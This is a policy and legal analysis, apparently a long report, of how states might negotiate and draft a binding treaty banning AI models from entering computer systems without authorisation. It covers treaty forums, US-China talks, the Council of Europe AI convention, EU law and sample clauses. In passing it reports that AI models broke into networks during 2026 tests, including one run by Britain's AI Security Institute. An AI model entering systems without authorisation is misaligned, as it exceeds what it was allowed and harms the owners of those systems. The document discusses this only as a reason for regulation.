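At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. The framework could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to use common terminology, produce comparable assessments and share lessons from serious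 incidents.

These measures would make a red line easier to enforce. For example, if every country used the same definition of an incident, a break-in that a company reported in one country would also count as an incident in another. But states could adopt all of these measures without prohibiting anything.

The deadline is also weak because Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He has promised to advise his successor on the subject, but the successor will have other priorities and cannot force states to negotiate. The Stimson Center, a think tank, argues that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams and cannot keep up with AI.

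### A protocol to an existing treaty

A protocol to an existing treaty could save time because the treaty already has members, meetings and rules of procedure. But the drafters would have to accept those rules, including any that let one state block a decision.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons shows how much the choice of forum matters. It has been ratified by 128 countries, and states have used it to regulate particular weapons through separate protocols. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

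In November 2026, its members met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Campaigners said most countries supported work towards a new treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit such weapons.

The conference did not adopt their proposal. It agreed only to two more years of talks, in which states will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, but critics pointed out that states had already been discussing the subject for more than a decade.

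States can sometimes agree on a ban by consensus. In 1995, parties to the same convention adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons were in wide use. The United States, China and Russia later joined it. These lasers had limited military value, whereas the major powers are now investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Consensus therefore seems workable for a red line only if no powerful state expects to lose much by accepting it.

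A protocol to a cybercrime treaty would suit the rule on computer systems better than a weapons convention would, since the break-ins of 2026 involved civilian models and no armed conflict. The Council of Europe's AI convention is another possibility, but China took no part in negotiating it.

### A coalition of willing states

A coalition can move quickly because it begins with governments that already agree. If one of them changes its mind, the others can continue without it.

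The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the clearest precedent. After talks under the conventional weapons treaty had produced only limited restrictions, Canada invited willing states in October 1996 to negotiate a complete ban. They signed the new treaty 14 months later, in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia have never joined.

AI agreements have followed a similar pattern. Neither the United States nor China signed the September 2026 leaders' call to control frontier models. French president Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

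#### The military AI declaration

Even a voluntary text can lose support as it becomes more specific. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a voluntary declaration on military AI. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and South Korea signed it, but the United States and China did not.

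Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at an earlier summit. According to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies this time, even though the declaration was not binding. Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some governments reluctant to sign.

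The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side would be better off if both showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. A coalition cannot remove that fear if the rivals its members worry about stay outside it.

The problem is less serious for the rule on computer systems than for military AI. An army might gain an advantage from a faster autonomous weapon, but a company gains little when its model breaks into someone else's network. The main burden on the company is the testing and safeguards needed to prevent such break-ins, which could delay a release.

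#### Europe's hopes after the US midterms

Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU is trying again to secure a global agreement on AI. The EU hopes that November's midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, have weakened President Trump. Surveys suggested that concerns about AI and data centres influenced voters. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees Congress as a possible partner for talks on worldwide AI rules, but does not expect quick results.

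The result may help, but it does not give Congress control of American diplomacy. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds majority. Congress would have less difficulty passing a domestic law similar to a red line, and that law would make it easier for a later president to join a treaty.

The EU is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The G20 is a forum of major economies whose members include the EU, the United States, China, India and Russia. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband told the UN Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*).

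G20 declarations depend on consensus and are not binding. A coalition could therefore use the G20 to win support for its text, but would do better to adopt it elsewhere. Canada has proposed a separate Technology Stability Board for AI, which CeSIA and The Future Society have asked EU leaders to support.

### A start between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the leading developers. Each would need only the other's consent, but either could end the talks at any time.

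The United States and China have agreed on a narrow principle before. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In 2026, Trump and Xi widened the discussion to AI incidents and other military decisions.

#### The dialogue and incident channel

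On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the official fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews.com staff, reports that China's State Council confirmed both points in similar words but kept the term "AI".

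Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were discussing risks such as uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), the White House document did not specify how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would require its use. It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have to tell China if an American company's model entered a Chinese hospital's network.

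Such a warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. China might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government, and its own automated defences might retaliate. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two proposals from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts:

- Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
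- Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, protection for sectors such as energy and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. Calls on a hotline may also go unanswered. Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that junior Chinese officers cannot respond until senior leaders have agreed on a position. Reaching that agreement could take days, while an automated exchange of cyberattacks might escalate in minutes.

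#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said this meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

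Bessent's first version covers every military decision that AI makes, while the second covers only the launch of major operations. An AI system that chose individual targets during a battle could violate the first version but comply with the second.

China's account was more general. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

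Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice. They have not published a definition of a "major" action or a way to check compliance. It is also unclear how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves an AI system's list of targets in a few seconds is involved, but may not have made a real decision.

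Trump's other statements leave room for further talks but not for much openness. After Shenzhen, he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But in September he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A treaty with inspections would require some of that openness.

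The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. They have not yet announced any rule for private developers, so their agreements would not have prohibited the break-ins of 2026.

### Whether rivals can agree on red lines

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), James Lewis (2026) doubts that governments are ready for any formal agreement on AI. He argues that countries must first see the same danger and agree that it needs a response. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a shared fear, but he sees no equivalent for AI.

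Lewis also argues that each additional participant makes agreement harder, so the UN is the wrong place to begin. He thinks an agreement without China would have limited value, but that China might use negotiations to slow the United States down. He says that in earlier arms talks, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

Lewis published this in August, before the September summit. China has since agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, so his claim that it seemed unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously now looks too strong. But an incident channel is far from a treaty, and his warning about thresholds still matters. A capability limit would affect American developers first if they are ahead, whereas a ban on unauthorised entry would apply equally to weaker and stronger models.

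The US government's objection is about who should make the rules. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios told the Security Council that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, and that American legislators should regulate for Americans and other countries should regulate for their own people.

This objection applies directly to the independent international body that the Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes. It is weaker against a treaty that Congress would write into American law and an American regulator would enforce. But Trump has also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so his administration might refuse even such a treaty.

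Supporters reply that red lines are the least that rivals can agree on. Countries do not need to trust each other, or want the same kind of society, to oppose something that would harm them all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposed to the Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio argued that no country could contain the risks of advanced AI alone.

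The events of 2026 partly support this argument. The United States and China found common ground on human control while competing for the lead in AI. But in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the conference on autonomous weapons failed to agree on binding rules. Governments seem much more willing to endorse a principle than to accept a legal duty that others can enforce against them.

The best candidates for a first treaty are therefore bans on things that powerful states already do not want to do. Unauthorised entry into computer systems by a private company's model fits fairly well, since it can embarrass the developer's home country and harm any other. Hacking by intelligence agencies does not fit, because neither power is likely to give it up. A rule acceptable to both would probably have to exclude such operations, which would leave a large gap.

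### Which states should join first

A coalition that other states can join later has the best chance of producing a binding ban soon. The United States and China could continue their own talks in the meantime, and the coalition should invite both to the negotiations without giving either a veto.

The EU would be a valuable first member because it can already fine developers that sell in its market, including American and Chinese ones. Britain's membership would bring its AI Security Institute under the ban, which matters because the institute ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Finland and Norway have taken the lead by launching the September call.

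The treaty should enter into force after a small number of ratifications and should not name any country whose membership is essential. The ban on unauthorised entry could apply immediately, since most members already prohibit hacking. The duty to satisfy a regulator before testing or releasing a capable model would be harder to accept, because members might fear that developers would move elsewhere. Drafters could therefore delay that duty:

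> This treaty enters into force when ten states have ratified it. The prohibition on unauthorised entry applies to each party from the day the treaty enters into force for it. The duty to demonstrate adequate safeguards applies to all parties from the day both the United States and China have joined, or three years after entry into force, whichever is earlier.

The figures are only examples. The three-year limit prevents the United States or China from delaying the safeguards indefinitely by staying out. Until the duty takes effect, members would have to rely on their national laws to prevent break-ins.

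## Writing a treaty that fits the law already in force

A red lines treaty would join a large body of existing law. Its drafters would have to decide whether to attach it to the only general AI treaty so far, and which rule applies when treaties conflict. They would also have to satisfy the EU, whose own law limits the treaties and tribunals it can accept.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

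The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also have measures on matters such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability, give people effective ways to complain, and assess and reduce risks.

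States have a lot of freedom in how they apply the principles in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The convention's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes these principles as deliberately general and says that existing laws, or even non-binding guidance, may be enough to carry them out. It adds that the convention is not meant to create new human rights obligations.

#### Private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The party must declare its choice and can change it at any time.

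Three declarations appear in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database:

- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not specify.
- The EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, and will do so through the AI Act.

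According to the Explanatory Report, "other appropriate measures" can include voluntary ones. A government could therefore comply by relying on company commitments. This is a poor template for a red lines treaty because private companies build most of the leading models. The EU's declaration is much firmer, but under it any gap in the AI Act is also likely to be a gap in how the EU carries out the convention.

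#### Exemptions

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention covers the civilian ones.

The convention's exemption for research is narrower than the one in the AI Act. It exempts systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably apply to a hacking test with an open internet connection, because the test could expose strangers' medical records. Its application would be harder to argue if the test could reach only a company's technical data.

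#### The clause on bans

Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe calls such bans "red lines" on its website.

Article 16(4) lets each party decide which uses are incompatible and whether a ban is the right response, so it does not itself prohibit anything. A government could examine social scoring, conclude that it was acceptable, and still comply. The article also refers only to uses of AI, so it would not require a government to consider a ban on models that break into computer systems without being instructed to.

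#### Supervision

Each party must have an independent national body to oversee compliance. The parties will also meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that.

No court has the power to settle disputes under the convention. Parties that disagree must negotiate or choose another peaceful method. The lack of a court makes the convention easier to join, but a government that interpreted its duties very loosely would face little more than criticism.

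### Why the convention is not yet in force

The convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

By 23 October 2026 the Framework Convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027. Strictly speaking, a treaty has no parties until it is in force, although the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the "first Party".

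The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately. At least three of the four missing ratifications must therefore come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. Switzerland was discussing its path to ratification in September.

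The United States, Canada and Japan have also signed the convention. Work on it began in 2019, and seven years later even this very flexible treaty is not in force.

### Whether to attach a red lines protocol

A protocol is legally possible. The convention's preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues", and the Conference of the Parties can consider additions. A protocol would also be easier to adopt than an amendment, because states that disliked the protocol could stay out of it, while an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

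The protocol would inherit a ready-made definition of an AI system and a secretariat. The convention also forbids reservations, with one exception: a federal state can protect the powers of its constituent states, which the central government then only has to encourage to act. But the drafters would have to depart from the convention in at least four places:

- They would have to require every party to bind private companies, with no choice of "other appropriate measures".
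- They would have to cover break-ins that do not affect human rights.
- They would have to replace the duty to consider bans with an actual ban.
- They would need their own rules on who can join.

The last point matters most for China, India and Brazil, which did not take part in the negotiations. Such states can join the convention only by invitation, after it enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties, so a single party could keep China out. The protocol could have more open rules, but China might still be reluctant to join an addition to a European human rights treaty.

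A separate treaty therefore seems better. It could copy the useful parts of the convention without having to wait for four more ratifications.

### When two treaties conflict

Many treaties overlap without conflicting. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalize entering a computer system intentionally and without right. A red line that also covered unintentional entry by AI models would go further, but a state could easily comply with both.

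Two treaties conflict when a state cannot comply with both, and inspections of AI models could cause such a conflict. Under the CPTPP, a trade agreement among countries mostly around the Pacific, a party may not require access to source code as a condition for the sale of mass-market software from another party. If a red lines treaty required regulators to inspect a model's code before release, a state in both treaties could face contradictory duties. The CPTPP has exceptions that might help, and it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as source code.

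Article 30 of the Vienna Convention sets the default rules for successive treaties on the same subject. If one treaty states that it is subject to another, the other prevails. Otherwise, the later treaty normally prevails between states that belong to both. If one state belongs to both treaties and the other to only one, the treaty they share applies between them.

Suppose that Japan joins both the CPTPP and the red lines treaty, Canada does the same, Australia is only in the CPTPP, and Brazil is only in the red lines treaty:

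| Japan's relations with | Treaty that applies to the inspection |
|---|---|
| Canada | The red lines treaty, because it is later |
| Australia | The CPTPP |
| Brazil | The red lines treaty |

Japan could therefore breach the CPTPP by demanding source code from an Australian developer. A clause in the red lines treaty giving it priority over trade agreements would not remove Australia's rights under the CPTPP, because Article 34 of the Vienna Convention prevents a treaty from creating duties for a state without its consent.

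The safest solution is to avoid the conflict. Drafters could let regulators test a model's behaviour without requiring access to its code. They could also allow demands for code only as part of a specific investigation, although they would need to check that each relevant trade agreement allows this.

Lawyers disagree about how similar two treaties must be to concern the "same subject", so relying on Article 30 alone is risky. The one clear exception to the ordinary rules is that duties under the UN Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. A binding Security Council decision on AI would therefore override a conflicting trade agreement.

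### Floor, savings and disconnection clauses

Drafters can replace some of the default rules with clauses of their own. The Council of Europe convention contains examples of three common types.

#### Floor clauses

A floor clause lets each party adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires. Article 22 of the convention, for example, allows parties to grant "a wider measure of protection".

A clause in a red lines treaty permitting stricter national law would let Britain ban all testing of hacking ability outside government laboratories, even if the treaty required only that developers prevent break-ins. France would not gain the same freedom because, according to the AI Act's first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, sale and use of AI systems unless it expressly authorises them to. A treaty that merely permits stricter law does not override this limit.

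#### Savings clauses

A savings clause preserves rights and duties under other law. Article 21 of the convention, for example, protects existing human rights and related legal obligations.

Drafters should keep any clause that preserves other agreements narrow. If the treaty stated that it did not affect "any other international agreement", a government could argue that the CPTPP's limits on access to source code took priority over the treaty's inspections. A better clause would preserve only duties that protect computer systems at least as well as the treaty does.

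#### Disconnection clauses

A disconnection clause lets EU members apply EU law among themselves instead of the treaty's own rules. Article 27(2) of the convention includes one, which also covers other parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. EU members must still respect the convention's object and purpose and apply the convention fully in relations with everyone else.

The EU wants such clauses so that its members do not have to follow two sets of rules for the same matter. But the clauses can create a gap if EU law is weaker than the treaty. Suppose a French developer's unreleased model enters a hospital's network during a test. The treaty applies in full if the hospital is in Britain, but if it is in Germany, France could argue that only EU law applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a test.

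A red lines treaty should therefore allow disconnection only where EU law provides at least the same protection. The EU could reasonably accept this condition, since it could amend the AI Act to comply.

### When the EU must join instead of its members

EU members cannot always join a treaty on their own. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Common rules are laws the EU has adopted for all its members.

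The principle comes from a 1971 judgment on a treaty about the working hours of lorry crews. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned that member states could undermine common rules by making their own agreements on subjects those rules already covered. In 2014 the Court applied the principle to Council of Europe negotiations on broadcasters' rights. It found that only the EU, and not its member states, could negotiate for the EU side, because EU law already largely covered the subject.

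The AI Act contains common rules on supplying and using AI, so the EU alone would probably have the power to agree to a treaty ban on supplying dangerous models. The Council of Europe convention followed this pattern. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) contains a proposed decision to approve it "on behalf of the Union".

A broader red lines treaty might not fit this pattern. National security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU could not accept limits on national intelligence agencies on its members' behalf. The usual solution is a mixed agreement, which the EU and its members conclude together. Ratification can be very slow. The EU and its members signed a trade agreement with Canada in 2016, and several members had still not ratified it in 2025, although most of it had applied provisionally since 2017.

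Drafters who want the EU to join quickly should therefore keep intelligence agencies out of the main treaty and put any limits on them in a separate protocol. This would leave the main treaty with the same gap as the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention.

The choice also affects entry into force. If the treaty required ratification by ten states, and the EU could join but its 27 member states could not, none of those states would count towards the ten. The drafters should specify how many ratifications the EU's ratification counts as.

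The EU needs time to join a treaty even when it acts alone, because the member states' governments must authorise the negotiations and approve the result, and the European Parliament must normally consent to a treaty of this kind. The EU signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024 and ratified it 20 months later. Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

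A red lines treaty might also find a majority in the European Parliament. Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that Parliament wants the EU to take a leading role. But the resolution dealt mainly with AI in democracy and public administration, so it is only weak evidence of support for a specific ban.

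### How a treaty would rank above the AI Act

A treaty that the EU has concluded binds its institutions and member states. In EU law, it ranks below the founding treaties but above ordinary legislation, including the AI Act.

Courts must therefore interpret the AI Act consistently with the treaty as far as the Act's wording allows. If the Act required "adequate" safeguards and the treaty banned unauthorised entry, a court could conclude that safeguards that regularly allowed such entry were inadequate.

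Second, the Court of Justice can set aside EU legislation that conflicts with a treaty, but only if the treaty's nature permits this and the relevant provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations argued that an EU directive on pollution violated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Court refused to test the directive against the convention because the convention did not give individuals rights they could rely on.

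The exact wording of a red line could therefore decide whether it has this effect. A ban on entry "without authorisation" is much more likely to have it than a duty to take "appropriate" measures.

A treaty's higher rank would not close every gap in the AI Act, so the EU would still have to amend the Act. A court cannot use interpretation to remove the exemption for testing before release, and the Commission cannot fine a developer under a treaty that does not provide for fines.

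### Why the EU Court limits outside tribunals

The Court of Justice has the final word on the meaning of EU law. It has repeatedly rejected agreements that would give another court a share of this role, or penalised members for going elsewhere:

- In 1991, it rejected a proposed court for the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to some of its neighbours. That court would have interpreted rules worded almost identically to EU law.
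- In 2006, it found that Ireland had broken EU law by suing the United Kingdom, then also a member, before a tribunal under the law of the sea. The dispute was about pollution from a nuclear plant.
- In 2014, it rejected a draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the agreement did not rule out similar disputes between members.

The Court does accept some tribunals, such as the one it approved in 2019 for disputes between investors and governments under the EU's trade agreement with Canada. That tribunal could consider EU law only as a matter of fact, had to follow the EU courts' interpretation of it, and could not annul EU legislation.

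A tribunal for red lines could work the same way. It could decide whether a model had entered a system without authorisation and whether the EU had met its duties, but not what the AI Act meant. Disputes between two EU members would go to the Court of Justice.

The 1991 decision also reveals a problem with building on the AI Act. If drafters copied the Act's definitions into the treaty, an outside tribunal would have to interpret words that also appear in EU law, and it might interpret them differently from the EU's own court. The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention requires a treaty to be interpreted according to the ordinary meaning of its terms. Article 31(1) also refers to the treaty's context and purpose, and a treaty on dangerous behaviour has a different purpose from a law that regulates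 a market.

The treaty should therefore state that its terms have their own meaning, even where they match those of the AI Act, and that no ruling on them binds the EU courts on EU law. Drafters could also take definitions from the OECD, as both the Act and the Council of Europe convention did for "AI system". This would reduce the overlap with the Act's wording only where the Act does not already use the OECD definition.

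### How a treaty can make a voluntary standard count

A treaty can give legal force to an otherwise voluntary standard, a technique drafters call incorporation by reference. Treaties on food safety and shipping do this in quite different ways.

#### Food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food standards body, adopts voluntary standards. Since 1995, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has normally required WTO members to base their food safety rules on these standards. A country whose rules conform to the standards is presumed to comply with the agreement, while a country that wants stricter protection must justify it scientifically.

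In July 1995 the Codex Commission approved limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The EU banned beef produced with these hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a rule "based on" a standard did not have to match it exactly. But it ruled against the EU because the EU had not supported its ban with an adequate risk assessment. The United States later received permission to impose retaliatory tariffs on $116.8 million of EU trade a year.

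A red lines treaty could borrow the presumption, so that a developer that tested its model by a recognised method would be presumed to have tested it adequately unless a regulator rebutted this with evidence. The presumption should not extend to the ban itself. If a model broke into a hospital's network, that would breach the ban however well the developer had tested the model.

The WTO agreement requires a country that wants stricter protection to justify it. A red lines treaty should instead make any country with weaker protection explain why. Drafters should also expect governments to fight much harder over a standard once it has legal consequences, as they did in the hormone vote.

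#### Shipping standards

Article 211 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires states to adopt laws against pollution from their ships that have at least the same effect as "generally accepted international rules and standards". These come mainly from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency. A state that has joined the Convention can therefore be bound by a generally accepted standard from a shipping treaty it has not ratified.

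This suits a red line better, because states remain free to go further. It also keeps the rules up to date. But the convention does not define "generally accepted", so it is hard to decide when a standard qualifies. For shipping, states can look at how many countries apply a rule and how much of the world's fleet those countries control. AI has no organisation like the IMO and few technical standards that the leading countries all follow, so the same wording would cause constant disputes.

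For now, drafters would do best to name each standard individually. One candidate is the provision in the G7's Hiroshima code on testing for offensive cyber capabilities in secure environments, but they would have to define "secure".

Standards bodies often charge for their documents, but any standard that becomes part of the law should be free to read. A small developer should not have to pay to find out what a treaty forbids. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing certain European standards for toys because they formed part of EU law.

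### Fixed texts and texts "as amended"

A treaty can refer to another text as it stood on a certain date, or to that text "as amended". The treaty's parties keep control if they fix the date, but the reference may become outdated, whereas including later amendments keeps it current but gives control to whoever can change the text.

| Reference in the treaty | Who controls later changes | Main danger |
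|---|---|---|
| The OECD definition of an AI system, as revised in November 2023 | The treaty's parties | The definition may become outdated |
| The same definition "as amended" | The OECD | China and India would have no vote on it |
| The AI Act "as amended" | The EU | The EU could relax everyone's duties |
| A developer's safety framework "as amended" | The developer | The developer could rewrite its own duties |
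| "Generally accepted" standards | No single body | Parties may disagree about which standards qualify |

The EU's 2026 delay to its high-risk rules shows that this danger is real, since the delay would have applied to any country that had accepted the AI Act "as amended". Some constitutions may also forbid a legislature to hand over its powers in this way.

The treaty should specify whether a reference to another text means a fixed version or the latest one. If it only cites "the OECD definition", a developer could rely on the old version while a regulator relied on the new one. For a prohibition, a fixed reference is usually safer, because states and companies need to know exactly what they may not do.

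### Keeping technical annexes up to date

Fixed references are practical only if the parties can update them. They can do this by putting technical details in an annex with its own amendment procedure.

Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, an annex amendment can take effect without each state ratifying it. After the parties adopt the amendment, they have at least ten months to object. It fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties have at least half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after that period ends, so at least 16 months after adoption, though normally not for a party that has objected.

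The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a faster and stricter procedure. Its parties can tighten the limits for chemicals that the protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of those voting, including majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision then binds every party, normally after six months, with no right to opt out. But adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

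Neither timetable is quick enough for a measure like perplexity, on which models can improve substantially within months. An annex on AI would need a shorter period, perhaps:

> An amendment to the testing annex requires a two-thirds majority of the parties. It takes effect after 90 days for every party that has not objected within that time.

The right to object makes the procedure easier to accept, but a state with a leading developer could use it to avoid a stricter test. The Montreal Protocol's procedure does not let states opt out this way. States might accept that kind of procedure if, as in the Protocol, it applied only to technical limits and not to new prohibitions.

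The EU would also need time before each vote. Before an international body adopts a decision with legal effects, the EU's member governments agree in the Council on the position the EU will take. In a 2014 case about wine standards, the Court of Justice applied this rule even to non-binding recommendations, because EU law referred to them. Drafters should therefore require enough notice before a vote, as well as time for objections after it.

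### A sample clause for unauthorised entry

The following clause applies these choices to the rule on computer systems. It would use the definitions of "enter" and "authorisation" from the treaty's main text.

The treaty could require each party to prohibit developers and operators under its jurisdiction from allowing an AI model, or a system containing one, to enter a computer system without authorisation during training, testing or use. A party could adopt stricter rules, but in relations between parties, no other agreement would justify weaker ones. Parties that are members of the European Union could apply EU law in their relations with one another if it provides at least the same protection, but their duties to all other parties would remain unchanged. The treaty would use the definition of "AI system" that the OECD adopted in November 2023, and later changes to that definition would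 apply only if the parties adopted them.

Paragraph 1 mentions both models and systems because the AI Act treats them differently. A model is usually only one component of a system, so if the paragraph mentioned only models, a developer could argue that the surrounding software had broken in, not the model.

| Situation | AI Act today | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| A released model enters a company's system while working for a customer | No ban on the entry itself | The EU must introduce one, for example in Article 5 |
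| An unreleased model enters a company's system during a test | Disputed | The EU must ban this too, which probably means amending Article 2(8) |
| A French developer's model enters a German hospital's system during a test | Disputed | France cannot rely on weaker EU law, because of the condition in paragraph 3 |
| A member state wants a stricter ban than the EU's | The Act may prevent it | No change, because paragraph 2 does not override EU law |
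| An intelligence agency uses a dedicated AI system to enter a foreign network | Exempt | Unclear, because "operators" could include the agency |
| An American developer's model enters a French company's system from California | Disputed | The United States has no duty unless it joins |

The clause has two weaknesses. Paragraph 2 protects the ban only between parties, so a state outside the treaty could still enforce its rights under an older trade agreement. The word "operators" could prevent the EU from joining alone, since it might cover national intelligence agencies. An express exemption for national security would solve this problem, but the ban would then not cover state hacking.

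The EU should amend the AI Act before the treaty binds it, or the EU will be in breach from the first day. The change need not take long, since legislators added the bans on sexual imagery within about five months. But they would have to reopen the testing exemption, which developers and researchers would probably defend much more strongly than anyone defended "nudification" apps.

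## Turning company commitments into duties of states

A treaty can give legal force to a voluntary standard, but AI developers' promises are harder to use this way than standards for beef or shipping, because each developer writes its own policy and can rewrite it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines nevertheless proposes an agreement that would enforce these promises and hold all advanced developers to "shared thresholds". Under a treaty, each state would have to write the promises into its own law and be accountable to the other parties for enforcing them.

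### What companies have promised

Developers made their main joint promises in Seoul in 2024, at the White House in September 2026 and in Paris in November 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three documents.

#### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations signed at first. The number later rose to 20.

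Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Each signatory also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

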